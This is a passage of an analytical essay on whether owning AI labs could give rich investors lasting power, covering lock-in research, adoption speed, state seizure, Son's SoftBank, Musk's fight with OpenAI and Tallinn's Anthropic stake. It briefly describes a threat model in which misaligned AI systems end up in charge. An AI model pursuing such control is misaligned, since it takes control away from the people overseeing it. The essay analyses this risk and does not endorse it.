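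Finnveden and his co-authors are most confident about storing goals and about defending an institution that already dominates. They are less sure that anyone can give AI systems exactly the intended goals and keep them fixed. If this fails, they expect misaligned AI systems to end up in charge, and the owner would lose control along with everyone else. They report an analysis suggesting that dictators would stay in power only about four years longer on average if they did not age, so longer lives alone would do little to extend their rule.

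For a wealthy investor, the paper's most important limit is its starting point. It assumes that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up the institution, or that the institution is already dominant, and examines whether it could last. It only briefly discusses how likely that starting point is, or how a private owner would reach it. An investor who cites lock-in as the reason to own a lab is assuming that ownership would lead to that position, which is the hardest part.

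### Slow adoption, strong states and short leads

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject the idea that AI will soon do most work. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish inventing a method from building useful products, and both from the slower process of people changing how they work. Factories took about 40 years to gain much from electricity because owners first had to redesign buildings and retrain workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to spread too, especially in hospitals and other places where mistakes are dangerous, and people to spend more of their working time supervising it.

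Anthropic's sales growth shows that some customers adopt AI much faster than factories adopted electricity. But its annualized revenue for the first half of 2026 is about 0.03% of world output. Slow adoption would not refute the economic argument, but the effects it predicts would take a working lifetime or more, giving rivals time to catch up and voters time to change the tax laws.

States are the more serious obstacle. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, now favours letting people around the world buy shares in AGI companies, partly because shareholders get both profit and votes. He also notes that, whoever owns the shares, a company's home government can forbid products, stop the development of more advanced models, impose special taxes or seize the company. Share ownership is therefore not secure, and much of his proposal consists of ways to make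 seizure harder, such as public pledges, treaties and data centres spread over several countries.

In the discussion under *Superintelligence 7* (Grace, 2014), part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano said he thought a dominant company was much more likely to have its assets confiscated than to take over the world's resources unpunished. He estimated that a team with a $1 billion budget that became 1,000 times as productive would still be smaller than the world's armed forces, and that at 10,000 times it would have only a modest fraction of world output. The largest labs now spend perhaps 20 times as much as that imaginary team, so the productivity jump they would need is correspondingly smaller, though still enormous.

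A state can quickly reduce a wealthy technology owner's influence, as China did with Jack Ma. In November 2020, regulators stopped the stock market listing of Ant Group, the payments company he had founded, two days before trading was due to begin. Ma had criticised regulators in a speech the month before, and he largely disappeared from public life after the listing was stopped.

Taxation is slower and harder to enforce. Trammell and Patel want a steep global tax on capital, and they expect democracies to find it easier to justify when income no longer depends on anyone's hard work. But owners can move capital abroad, and high returns would speed up the move. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries. One raises its tax, so the investor puts all new investment in the other. The low-tax country would have twice as much of the investor's capital after about a decade at a 5% return,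 or in less than a year at a 100% return. Albrecht opposes the tax because, he argues, while workers still matter to production, it would leave them with less equipment to use and lower wages.

In Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, the analyst Ben Thompson disputes the premise that ownership would survive at all. According to Slashdot's *Stratechery Pushes Back on AI Capital Dystopia Predictions*, he finds it contradictory to imagine AI powerful enough to do everything while property law carries on as before. The argument is strong against investors who expect their shares to protect them, but weaker against an owner who controls the systems directly and so would not depend on a court.

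Current leads are also short. In May 2026 the research institute Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models, whose developers publish the numbers learned in training so that anyone with suitable hardware can run them, were about four months behind the best models overall. It also found that the top place on its capabilities index, which combines many tests into one score, changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, or about once every seven weeks.

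A count of changes at the top doesn't show how far ahead each leader was, and some labs keep their best models private for months. Published models also need chips to run on. If capable models become cheap and common, the profits may go to the owners of chips, data centres and electricity rather than to the labs. Even so, the record is hard to reconcile with the idea that an early stake in one lab secures a lasting position, because a lead that lasts seven weeks has little time to compound.

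### Could automated research make a later lead permanent?

People who hold the lasting-influence view reply that these figures come from a period when human researchers did most of the work. Once AI systems can do the research, the lab with the best systems improves them fastest, and the improved systems do the next round of research. If this made progress ten times as fast, a lab four months ahead would make 40 months of progress at today's rate before its nearest rival reached the same starting point. The rival would then speed up too, but it would still face a far more capable opponent for as long as the leader stayed ahead.

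The leader would have to use its temporary advantage to gain something lasting, such as control of the chip supply, better weapons or an agreement that others could not refuse. Several things could prevent this. Testing new ideas takes computing power as well as clever researchers, and a lab that rents its chips can be cut off. Spies might steal the model. Katja Grace pointed out that until a project's own systems do most of the work of improving it, most of its progress comes from the outside world, which suggests that the outside world is improving at a similar pace before then.

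Christiano thought the outcome depended on surprise. If the world suddenly discovered that AI research capacity mattered more than anything else, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources could end up with 90%. If people saw the change coming, they would bid up the price of that capacity, copy it or regulate it in advance. Investors, officials and journalists now discuss this scenario openly, so it would be less of a surprise than in 2014, though governments often know about a danger for years without acting on it.

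The short leads seen so far therefore can't settle the question, but later leads could. If automated research makes leads permanent, the lead should change hands less often and open-weight models should fall further behind as labs hand over more of their research to AI. Frequent changes of leader after that handover would be strong evidence against the view.

### Masayoshi Son and SoftBank

Among large investors, Masayoshi Son, who founded SoftBank and owns roughly a third of it, has come closest to this argument in his public statements. In June 2025 he told shareholders that he wanted SoftBank to become the largest provider of platforms for artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, within ten years. He compared that position to those of Microsoft, Amazon and Google. A year later, according to Japan Herald's *SoftBank's CEO outlines 4 pillars to drive AI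 expansion*, Son, then 68, said SoftBank would concentrate on AI models, chips, infrastructure and robotics, and that he meant to stay in charge for another 10 to 15 years.

SoftBank has invested accordingly. Sina's *孙正义豪赌AI！宣布全面转向“ASI时代”基础设施* (2026), a Chinese report of the same meeting, puts SoftBank's total investment in OpenAI at about $65 billion and says Son called OpenAI and the chip designer Arm the core engines of SoftBank's long-term goal. The total is close to what SoftBank had committed by early 2026, so the June figure probably included money promised but not yet paid. SoftBank's 13% stake was worth roughly $110 billion at OpenAI's 2026 valuation. SoftBank is also a partner in Stargate, OpenAI's data centre venture.

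Some of Son's claims can be checked. NDTV's *'Superintelligence Can Become Super Dangerous'* reported that in October 2026 he repeated a projection that AI and learning machines would account for at least 20% of world output by 2040, or $46 trillion. That implies a world economy of $230 trillion, which would require growth of 4% to 5% a year before adjusting for inflation, much like the past decade's. The projected share for AI is bold, but it leaves most of the economy outside AI. Under this forecast, AI would be a very profitable industry, but its early owners would fall far short of owning nearly everything.

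Other statements are closer to sales talk. In 2024 Son predicted that AI would be 10,000 times as smart as a person by 2035, though nobody has a scale for measuring that. He held similar views long before he invested in OpenAI, predicting in 2017 that computers with an IQ of 10,000 would arrive within 30 years. But he had a financial motive then too, because that year he raised the first Vision Fund, a technology fund of nearly $100 billion, from Saudi Arabia, Abu Dhabi and others. In an interview summarised by nextbigwhat's *Masayoshi Son* (2026), he said that AI would dwarf everything he had done before, including his investment in Alibaba, and that companies should speed it up. He has $65 billion in OpenAI, which gives him an obvious financial reason to say so.

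Nine days before that summary appeared, Son said in Kyoto that superintelligence could be "super dangerous" in the wrong hands and that countries needed to cooperate to control it. NDTV called this uncharacteristic. Statements against a speaker's own interest are usually more believable, and this one followed a series of security breaches by AI models. But Son was speaking alongside a White House adviser, and his warning also suggests that some people can be trusted with superintelligence. He can sincerely hold both positions if he thinks the world should build the technology quickly and people like him should own it.

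The size and concentration of SoftBank's investment are the best evidence that Son believes what he says, but they don't show that his judgement is good. He has often bet very large sums on his beliefs about the future, and some of those beliefs were wrong. *From Jack Ma to Robot Ma* (Singh, 2026) recounts how he turned $20 million in Alibaba into tens of billions, backed the office company WeWork before it collapsed, and sold SoftBank's shares in Nvidia before AI made them enormously valuable. His humanoid robot, Pepper, failed, and he has since considered a stake of up to $6 billion in another robot maker, 1X Technologies.

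It is harder to tell whether Son wants lasting influence or a very large return. His best-known statements concern the economic steps of the argument, and he has not publicly claimed that AI will free rulers from needing other people. His holdings suggest that he is preparing for the possibility that any lab's lead will be short. SoftBank owns almost nine-tenths of Arm, whose designs go into many companies' chips, and it invests in data centres and robots that could serve whichever lab is ahead. It controls Arm but holds only a minority of OpenAI, so Son can direct the chip business himself, but the lab he has spent the most on answers to a different board.

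## Elon Musk's attempts to control an AI developer

Unlike Masayoshi Son, who put about $65 billion into a lab he does not run, Elon Musk has sought control of one. He stopped his regular donations to OpenAI in September 2017, when talks about who would control it broke down. He has since founded his own lab, led a bid for OpenAI and sued its leaders. The lawsuit made years of private emails, texts and notes public, so his dealings with OpenAI are better documented than any other funder's dealings with a lab.

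The record warrants some caution because OpenAI chose and published many of the best-known emails while defending itself against Musk. Several of the most quoted details, such as his remark about leaving control to his children, come only from accounts that people on OpenAI's side gave years later.

### A rival to Google

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up incubator Y Combinator, emailed Musk that he thought it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a non-profit, with start-up-style pay for the staff if it worked. Musk answered that it was probably worth a conversation. Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces the exchange from the court exhibits. Musk already feared Google's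 lead, having quarrelled with its co-founder Larry Page over the dangers of AI and failed to buy DeepMind before Google did.

By that November Altman had a plan for a charity whose board would include himself, Musk and the researcher Ilya Sutskever. The board would have to approve the release of any technology that might endanger humanity. Musk replied that the structure didn't seem optimal and that it was "probably better to have a standard C corp with a parallel nonprofit", according to emails that OpenAI (2024) published that December. A C corp is an ordinary company with shareholders. Musk did not ask for control, and his stated objection was that combining a charity's salary with stock in Y Combinator would confuse the staff's incentives.

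Musk also pushed for a larger public pledge than the $100 million the founders had planned to raise. In an email quoted by OpenAI (2024), he wrote that they should announce $1 billion to avoid "sounding hopeless", and that he would cover whatever others did not provide. He testified in 2026 that he gave roughly $38 million, in quarterly donations and office rent, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). This was less than 4% of the announced sum, but most of the other named backers gave less. In November 2017 Greg Brockman, OpenAI's co-founder, noted Musk's complaint that he had expected to be one donor among several but had ended up providing 70% of the cash. A donor who provides that much of the money could easily come to think of the organisation as partly his.

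### The negotiations of 2017

OpenAI needed far more money than its donors had given. In July 2017 Sutskever told Musk that the lab should go from 600 specialised chips to 5,000 as soon as possible, and that AGI could ultimately be built with less than $10 billion of hardware. That upper limit was about 70 times all the donations the non-profit ever raised. Brockman texted Shivon Zilis, Musk's go-between, that Musk thought a non-profit had been right early on but might not be any longer. When an OpenAI program beat top professionals at the video game Dota 2 in one-on-one matches that August, Musk called it "the triggering event" for the next step.

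The next step was a for-profit company, and the argument was over who would control it. Altman testified that Musk first asked for 90% of the equity and later softened his demand, "but it always was a majority" (Hairsine, 2026, *OpenAI boss Sam Altman says Musk wanted control of company*). The 90% figure rests on Altman's word, but a text message also supports his claim that Musk wanted a majority. On 4 September 2017, Zilis texted Brockman that Musk sounded "fairly non-negotiable on his equity being between 50-60".

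Musk set out his terms for the board himself, in an email to Sutskever on 13 September. Investors in the first round, a large majority of whose money would be his own, would appoint four directors. Brockman, Sutskever and Altman would hold three seats, and each new lead investor would probably bring another director. The share of votes that Musk's side held would depend on how far the board grew:

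| Size of the board | Directors from Musk's round | Their share of the votes |
|---|---|---|
| 7, before any others joined | 4 | 57% |
| 12, his rough target | 4 | 33% |
| 16, if the board was really deciding "the fate of the world" | 4 | 25% |

Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly". OpenAI quotes only the first half of that sentence in its commentary on the email, but prints the full message underneath. Musk called 25% his minimum comfort level. He added that if everyone else invited on to the board was truly against him and the founders, "we should probably lose".

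But he also proposed that each new director would need the approval of all but one of the existing directors. Any two directors on a board of seven could therefore block an appointment, so Musk's four directors could have kept their majority for as long as he liked by blocking new ones. This lends some support to Altman's testimony that Musk claimed to want control only in the early days but would not sign a contract saying so.

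OpenAI says Musk also insisted on being chief executive, and that he said on one call that he did not care about equity for himself but needed to accumulate $80 billion for a city on Mars. No published document from 2017 gives that figure. If it is accurate, he wanted the shares for their financial value, but to fund another project rather than to enrich himself. A 55% stake would be worth $80 billion only if OpenAI were worth about $145 billion, so he would have been expecting either enormous success at OpenAI or a large contribution from his other companies.

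Altman also testified that his co-founders asked Musk what would happen to his control when he died. According to Altman, Musk said something like "maybe I should pass it to my children", and that he hadn't thought about it a great deal. This offhand answer doesn't show that Musk planned to pass control to his children, but the founders had reason to ask, because shares, unlike the job of chief executive, pass to heirs even if their owner hasn't thought about it.

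The talks came close to agreement. On 15 September Musk's wealth manager, Jared Birchall, registered a public benefit corporation called Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, Inc. as the proposed new OpenAI. Five days later Sutskever sent Musk and Altman an email from himself and Brockman titled "Honest Thoughts". They wrote that they had been about to commit when they realised they had made a mistake. They said the proposed structure gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk had told them he did not want to control the final AGI, but the negotiation had convinced them that control mattered to him a great deal. They recalled him saying that he hated being chief executive but needed the title so that everyone would know who was in charge.

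They offered to give up their own equity and personal control, and to make themselves easy to fire, if Musk would work with them. They objected to any one person having that much power, even someone they admired. They also reminded Musk of his fear that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, could create an "AGI dictatorship", and argued that it made no sense to prevent one with a structure that would let Musk become a dictator if he chose.

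Sutskever and Brockman also questioned Altman. They asked why the title of chief executive was so important to him, whether AGI was truly his main motivation, and how it connected to his political goals. They admitted that they had not pressed the question of control because they were thinking about how much their shares might be worth in two or three years.

Musk replied the same day that he had had enough. He said the others could either leave and start something themselves or continue with OpenAI as a non-profit, and that he would stop funding it until they firmly committed to staying. Otherwise, he wrote, he was a fool "essentially providing free funding for you to create a startup". He did not respond to their argument about control. LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman covered salaries and running costs while Musk withheld his money, although Musk kept paying the rent on OpenAI's office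 until 2020.

### Tesla, and Musk's departure

In October 2017, according to OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), Zilis told Brockman and Sutskever that Musk now wanted two more seats on the non-profit's board and a promise from them not to quit for a time or to recruit colleagues for a rival. They never agreed. Soon afterwards, Musk began to argue that OpenAI should merge into Tesla, his electric car company.

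According to OpenAI, its researchers worked on fixing Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, after Musk asked for help in early 2017. Tesla then hired one of them, Andrej Karpathy. Musk's emails from early 2018 confirm that he wanted a merger. He forwarded a message proposing that OpenAI "attach to Tesla as its cash cow" and called it "exactly right". He wrote that Tesla was the only path with any hope of competing with Google, and that even then the chance was small.

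A merger with Tesla would have given Musk less formal control than the terms he had sought that September, because he owned only about a fifth of Tesla, a listed company with one vote per share. It would also have ended OpenAI's existence as an independent charity. Sutskever and Brockman had already pointed out, in a different context, that Tesla's duty to maximise returns for its shareholders did not fit OpenAI's mission. In November Brockman noted that the founders preferred a for-profit company to staying a non-profit, and preferred either to Tesla.

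On 31 January 2018 Musk told the founders that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google". He said he would either become much more involved or reduce his engagement to almost nothing and say so publicly. He would not accept a situation where "the perception of my influence and time doesn't match the reality". He seems to have minded having his name on a project he could not direct, a more ordinary motive than profit or power over the future.

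Musk left the board that February. OpenAI's announcement at the time gave a simpler reason, that his departure would remove a potential conflict of interest as Tesla did more work on AI. In December he put OpenAI's chance of being relevant compared with DeepMind and Google at "0%. Not 1%" unless it changed dramatically and raised billions of dollars a year.

When OpenAI set up its capped-profit company in March 2019, it sent Musk the announcement in advance. OpenAI says his only comment was a request to make explicit that he had no financial interest in the for-profit arm. It also says he turned down several offers of equity, and a message that Altman drafted to him in October 2022 mentions an offer from 2019. Refusing free shares is only weak evidence that Musk didn't care mainly about money, because by his own estimate they were close to worthless and he gave up little at the time.

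### Founding xAI during the call for a pause

Musk registered xAI in Nevada in March 2023. Later that month he signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology. The letter called on all labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. He announced xAI in July, and it released its first model, Grok, in November.

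Critics concluded that Musk wanted his competitors to pause while he caught up. In an email of 15 May 2023, which came out in a separate lawsuit over Twitter, he told a Twitter manager that purchases of AI chips were "necessary" but that xAI should pay for them. He was therefore equipping a lab less than two months into the pause he had called for, which adds to the critics' case.

xAI did not technically break the terms of the letter, because its first models were weaker than GPT-4. At xAI's launch, Musk said that he would pause the most advanced AI if he could, but that this wasn't realistic, so he would try to build it well instead. Altman had reasoned the same way about Google in 2015. The reasoning is coherent, but almost anyone who distrusts the leading labs could use it to justify starting another.

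### The offer for OpenAI

Musk sued OpenAI in a California court in February 2024, withdrew the case in June and sued again in federal court in August. In February 2025 a group of investors led by xAI formally offered $97.4 billion for the assets of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI. The board turned it down within days. Bret Taylor, OpenAI's chairman, testified that he was surprised, because an attempt by for-profit investors to buy the non-profit "felt contradictory to the spirit of the lawsuit". Altman suggested at the time that Musk was trying to slow down a competitor.

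The bid makes more sense as a legal move than Taylor acknowledged. OpenAI was then planning to become fully for-profit and compensate the charity for giving up control. A high outside offer would make it harder to underpay the charity. Musk's lawyers said he would withdraw the bid if OpenAI dropped the conversion and kept its charitable mission. That May, OpenAI dropped its plan to remove the non-profit from control. By January 2026, the charity still had control, and its stake in the restructured company was worth about $130 billion, about a third more than the bid.

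If the board had accepted the bid, however, xAI and its partners would have owned OpenAI. Someone without a rival lab could have made an offer intended only to set a fair price. Musk would have benefited whether the bid forced up the price, disrupted OpenAI's fundraising or succeeded, so it is poor evidence of which outcome he wanted.

### How many votes Musk says he needs

In January 2024 Musk wrote on X that he was uncomfortable making Tesla a leader in AI and robotics unless he had about 25% of the votes. He wanted enough votes to be influential, "but not so much that I can't be overturned". He had called the same percentage his minimum for OpenAI in 2017. He said he would accept a dual-class share structure, but he had been told a company registered in Delaware could not adopt one after listing.

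Musk again raised his control over Tesla on a call with investors in October 2025. Tesla was developing humanoid robots, and he asked whether shareholders could oust him after he had built an "enormous robot army". He said he would not feel comfortable building it without "a strong influence" over it. In November shareholders approved a pay award that could raise his stake from roughly 15% to about 25% if Tesla met certain targets over ten years.

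Musk's reasons for wanting more votes at Tesla were partly about safety, since he said he feared that outside advisers to institutional investors could get him removed. But the pay award would give him both the votes and shares worth up to about $1 trillion, so it doesn't show which he valued more. Musk threatened to build AI products outside Tesla if he did not get the votes, and he already had another company, xAI, where he could build them.

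In February 2026 SpaceX bought xAI with its own shares, in a deal that valued the lab at $250 billion, according to press reports. Musk expected to hold about 83.5% of SpaceX's votes after its listing in June, enough to prevent other shareholders from overruling him. At Tesla he had argued for a quarter of the votes, saying that others should be able to overrule him.

### The trial of 2026

Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial in Oakland, California, in late April 2026. He claimed that Altman, Brockman and OpenAI had unjustly enriched themselves and breached a charitable trust, a binding duty to use his gifts for the purpose he gave them for. He accused Microsoft of helping them. He sought about $150 billion in damages for OpenAI's charitable arm and asked the court to undo the for-profit restructuring and remove Altman and Brockman from their posts.

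Musk testified over three days and told the jury that the case was simple: "it's not OK to steal a charity." OpenAI's lawyers answered that nobody had promised to keep OpenAI a non-profit permanently, and that Musk knew this and sued because he could not control it. Sutskever, who had left OpenAI by then, said that Musk's push for a controlling stake "just felt aggressive to me" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*).

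Testimony also cast doubt on the honesty of Altman, OpenAI's main witness. Sutskever confirmed that in 2023 he had written a memo to the board accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", and two former directors explained why they had briefly dismissed Altman that year. That doubt affects the history of 2017 because some of the most striking claims about Musk, such as the 90% demand and his refusal to sign away control, depend on Altman's memory. Brockman testified that his own stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion.

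On 18 May the nine jurors took about two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late. The verdict form told them to stop if they reached that conclusion, so they never decided whether OpenAI had broken a promise or considered its argument that Musk's attempts to recruit its staff for a rival should count against him. The jury was only advisory, because judges decide claims of this kind, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding and dismissed the claims. She said "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the finding and that she had been ready to dismiss the case on the spot, according to Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*.

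According to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest*, the cut-off dates fell between August 2021 and August 2022, depending on the claim. Musk needed to show that the harm occurred after the relevant date, or that he could not have known of it before then. He wrote afterwards that Altman and Brockman had plainly enriched themselves and that "the only question is WHEN they did it", and promised to appeal.

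An appeal normally has to wait until the whole case is over, and part of Musk's case is still pending. On 19 May he asked the court for a separate final judgment on the claims he had lost, which would have let him appeal at once. As of August the judge had not entered one and Musk had not filed a notice of appeal, according to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese legal commentary that cites the court's docket. Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026), a news report from late November, still mentioned only his intention to appeal. xAI has appealed in a different lawsuit against OpenAI, about trade secrets.

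The claims that remain in Oakland concern competition. Musk and xAI argue that OpenAI and Microsoft shut out rivals by discouraging investors from funding them and by giving each other exclusive rights. The judge has doubted that these claims are plausible, given the "fierce competition" in AI. OpenAI has countersued for unfair competition and interference with its business, and a court-appointed mediator has been trying to settle everything since July. Musk's companies have a separate competition case against OpenAI in Texas over its deal to put ChatGPT on iPhones, and a jury is due to hear it in March 2027.

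### Musk's account and OpenAI's

Musk says that he was protecting a charity, that he wanted control of its commercial arm only at the start, and that he wanted to prevent any other single owner from controlling AGI. Documents from the time support more of this than OpenAI's commentary suggests. According to notes of a September 2017 call, he described the new company as "essentially philanthropic", said it was "absolutely vital" not to lose the moral high ground, and wanted the non-profit to continue in some form. He received no shares for the $38 million he gave, and the damages he asked for would have gone to OpenAI's charity rather than to him.

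Musk's best evidence is Brockman's journal. On 6 November 2017 Brockman wrote that "the true answer is that we want him out", that it would be "wrong to steal the non-profit from him", and that converting it to a for-profit company without Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt". OpenAI set up its for-profit arm without him sixteen months later.

OpenAI replies that the founders never lied to Musk because they never accepted his demand for a commitment to the non-profit. This answers the charge of lying, but it is a weaker answer to "morally bankrupt", which Brockman applied to the conversion itself. OpenAI's stronger defence is that Musk was no longer involved when the conversion happened. He had stopped his quarterly donations, left the board, said that the founders would fail, and told them in writing to raise billions a year "immediately or forget it", far more than any of them thought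 a charity could raise.

OpenAI says Musk objected to a for-profit company only when he could not run it. In 2017 he agreed that one was needed and had his wealth manager register it. He then tried to merge the charity into Tesla, which is hard to reconcile with protecting its charitable status. He saw the 2019 announcement of OpenAI's for-profit arm in advance but did not sue for almost five years. By then, ChatGPT had made OpenAI famous and he had a competing lab. Removing OpenAI's two leaders and undoing its structure would have helped that lab greatly.

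The timing of Musk's lawsuit is the strongest part of this account, and his explanation for it is only partly convincing. He says he was responding to deceptive conduct of the kind for which OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023. A donor could also accept a modest for-profit subsidiary in 2019 and object years later, once the sums had become vast. But Musk had to justify the delay in court, and the jury did not accept his reasons.

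The 2018 emails also weaken OpenAI's account. Each time Musk explained why he was leaving, he said that OpenAI could not catch Google with its existing funds, even when he had nothing left to negotiate. Someone who sincerely believed that would have left whether or not he wanted power. His forecast proved badly wrong, but many informed people would have shared it in 2018.

The two accounts conflict less than they appeared to in the lawsuit. Musk could have sincerely feared AGI having a single owner and still made an exception for himself. The accounts mainly disagree about whether he would have given up control once he had it, as he said he would. Sutskever and Brockman predicted that he would keep it "despite current intent to the contrary". He never got control of OpenAI, so the closest test is the lab he founded himself.

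xAI began as a public benefit corporation, the same legal form that Musk had chosen for OpenAI in 2017. According to press reports, it had dropped that status by May 2024, three months after he first sued OpenAI for abandoning its mission. One can argue that xAI is still in the early phase during which he always said he would need control, because it trails the leading labs and has not built anything like AGI. But SpaceX's listing was a natural moment to let some of that control go, and he kept more than four-fifths of the votes.

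## The view that a lab should be funded to keep it in safer hands

Elon Musk says he helped start OpenAI because he feared the wrong people would build AGI, and he came to think that he should be in charge of it. Other rich people with the same fear have bought small stakes in labs whose founders they trusted. Jaan Tallinn, the Skype programmer who led Anthropic's first funding round in 2021, wanted to "displace money that doesn't care", according to Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups*.

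The displacement argument assumes that a promising lab will find investors whatever any one person does. If a careful investor declines, a careless one buys the same shares and the lab raises the same money, so the careful investor's choice mainly affects who owns the shares. A careful owner could do good because they may have a voice in what the lab does and can spend any profit on making AI safer, whereas a venture firm would pass most of it to its own investors.

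Tallinn mostly uses "careless money" to mean money from people who never ask whether a company will do more harm than good. Start-ups outside AI very rarely do, so technology investors get out of the habit of checking. He has recalled an event in San Francisco where chief executives talked about creating lots of "externalities", the economists' word for side effects on other people, as though all of them were good.

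### Tallinn's investments

Tallinn was still at Skype when he began reading Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and is one of the best-known people warning that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. He told Hsu, a physicist who interviewed him in April 2026 for the podcast Manifold, that there were so many essays he wrote software to put them in order. In March 2009 Tallinn and Yudkowsky talked for four hours in a restaurant at San Francisco airport, and Tallinn came away convinced of the danger. He backed DeepMind and sat on its board before Google bought it. He later offered to pay for safety research at OpenAI, but in the end put no money in.

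He had met Dario Amodei through Yudkowsky's institute, and he got in touch immediately when he heard that Amodei was leaving OpenAI to start a company. *De alertar sobre los peligros de la IA a amasar una fortuna*, an article in the Argentine newspaper Ámbito, reports that before investing he asked Amodei to seek offers from venture capital firms. He wanted to take another investor's place without adding money that would speed up AI. Investors normally prefer no competition because rival offers raise the price, so this request is better evidence of his motive than anything he has said since. It would show that he displaced another investor only if a firm made an offer.

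He invested $60 million in Anthropic across its 2021 and 2022 funding rounds and still held 1.15% of the company after its May 2026 round. At the November offer price, that stake was worth about $15.6 billion, or 260 times what he invested. People familiar with the investment said he had not expected to make money from it, according to NDTV Profit's *This 'AI Doomer' Warned Of Threat To Humanity*, which relays a CNBC report.

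Tallinn had doubts even at the start. He was glad that a lab focused on safety would exist, but he also called it "proliferation" because another competitor might make everyone move faster.

### From "Plan A failed" to a defence based on money

Tallinn had co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which published the open letter of March 2023 calling for a pause. Neither Anthropic nor the other AI labs he had funded signed it. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, said the company had a policy of not signing petitions. "Plan A failed," Tallinn told Semafor soon afterwards, complaining that the labs were worried in private but avoided acting on it in public. He still thought Anthropic was far more careful than the others and credited it with holding back its chatbot, Claude, to deal with safety problems first. But he was not sure that Anthropic, or anyone, should be building such systems, and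 he now wanted governments to cap the computing power used to train them.

It is a fair test of his influence because signing would have hurt Anthropic's business. The company had just taken about $300 million from Google, and a pause would have delayed the products that the money was for. An investor's influence matters most when it goes against the lab's interests, and here it did not change the outcome.

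Tallinn later defended his investment in a written exchange with critics, and by then his argument was almost entirely about money. He said his policy was to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on safety. He argued that well-known AI founders raise money easily, so venture firms would probably have funded Anthropic from the start without him. He also said that he gives away more as his wealth grows, and that the world needs his donations most if AI advances quickly, which is also when his shares should be worth most.

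The last reason is a kind of insurance, and an invented example shows how it works. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that AI advances fast. A $10 million stake in a lab becomes $150 million if it does and nothing if it doesn't, while an index fund would turn the same money into $30 million either way. The average result is $30 million in both cases. Now suppose that a dollar given to safety work does three times as much good when AI is advancing fast:

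lab stake: 0.2 × 150 × 3 = 90

index fund: (0.2 × 30 × 3) + (0.8 × 30) = 42

The lab stake does more than twice as much good, although it makes no more money on average. But Tallinn admitted that the policy works badly if dangerous AI arrives very soon, because he can't easily sell shares in private companies. According to Ámbito, Anthropic barred some holders of more than 0.5% from selling for up to a year even after its listing, so he may have to wait until late 2027 for much of the money. In April 2026 he told Hsu that the decisive changes in AI were probably years rather than decades away.

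He has been donating without waiting for the Anthropic money. By one critic's count, grants listed by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes his donations, rose from $16 million in 2022 to $41 million in 2024. He says about half of his giving is not listed there.

### The grant to OpenAI

In March 2017, Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, agreed to give OpenAI $30 million over three years. Holden Karnofsky, who ran the couple's philanthropic adviser, Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy said at the time that it expected the main benefit to come from the partnership, particularly the chance to help shape OpenAI's approach to safety and governance.

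Because the grant was a gift, it could not produce profits to spend on safety later, so only Karnofsky's influence could justify it. Open Philanthropy could reasonably think that the money itself would change little, because OpenAI's founders had announced pledges of $1 billion. But OpenAI received far less than that, and the $30 million turned out to be about a third of everything it received from donors other than Musk.

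The grant gave Karnofsky one vote on a board he did not control. OpenAI set up its capped-profit company in 2019, while he was a director, and Anthropic's future founders left the following year. Outsiders know too little about what he argued for on the board to say whether OpenAI would have been less careful without him. He stepped down in 2021 because his wife, Daniela Amodei, had co-founded Anthropic. They were already engaged at the time of the grant, and he was sharing a house with her brother Dario, who then worked at OpenAI. Open Philanthropy disclosed both facts, but they make it harder to judge how far the grant rested on an impartial view of the lab.

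Moskovitz then backed Anthropic's first round, through Open Philanthropy according to NDTV Profit. Press reports say he later moved a stake in the company into a non-profit vehicle. Such a transfer gives him no more say in what Anthropic does, but it commits the profits to charity in advance, so the donation doesn't depend on his good intentions after the shares have risen.

### FTX and the foundations that bought its shares

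Sam Bankman-Fried belonged to effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence to try to do the most good, and said he was making money to give it away. In 2022 his exchange, FTX, paid $500 million for non-voting Anthropic shares. This gave him a much larger stake than Tallinn's but less formal say, which would make sense for someone who cared only about spending the profits.

The profits never reached any safety cause. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud in 2023 for taking his customers' money, and the proceeds of the shares went to FTX's creditors. In the first of its sales, the bankruptcy estate got $884 million for nearly 30 million shares. Those shares, adjusted for the ten-for-one split, would have been worth about $25 billion at Anthropic's offer price in November 2026.

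Three foundations bought just under 250,000 of those shares in 2024, according to ImpactAlpha's *With stakes in Anthropic, impact investors seek a seat*. The Ford Foundation paid $5 million, the Nathan Cummings Foundation $1 million, and Omidyar Network, the philanthropic firm of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, $1.5 million. Together they bought less than 1% of the shares sold. They had no side agreement with Anthropic but hoped to talk with it regularly, mainly about giving workers a say when their employers adopt AI. Mike Kubzansky, who ran Omidyar Network, said "we're under no illusions" about how much influence this would bring.

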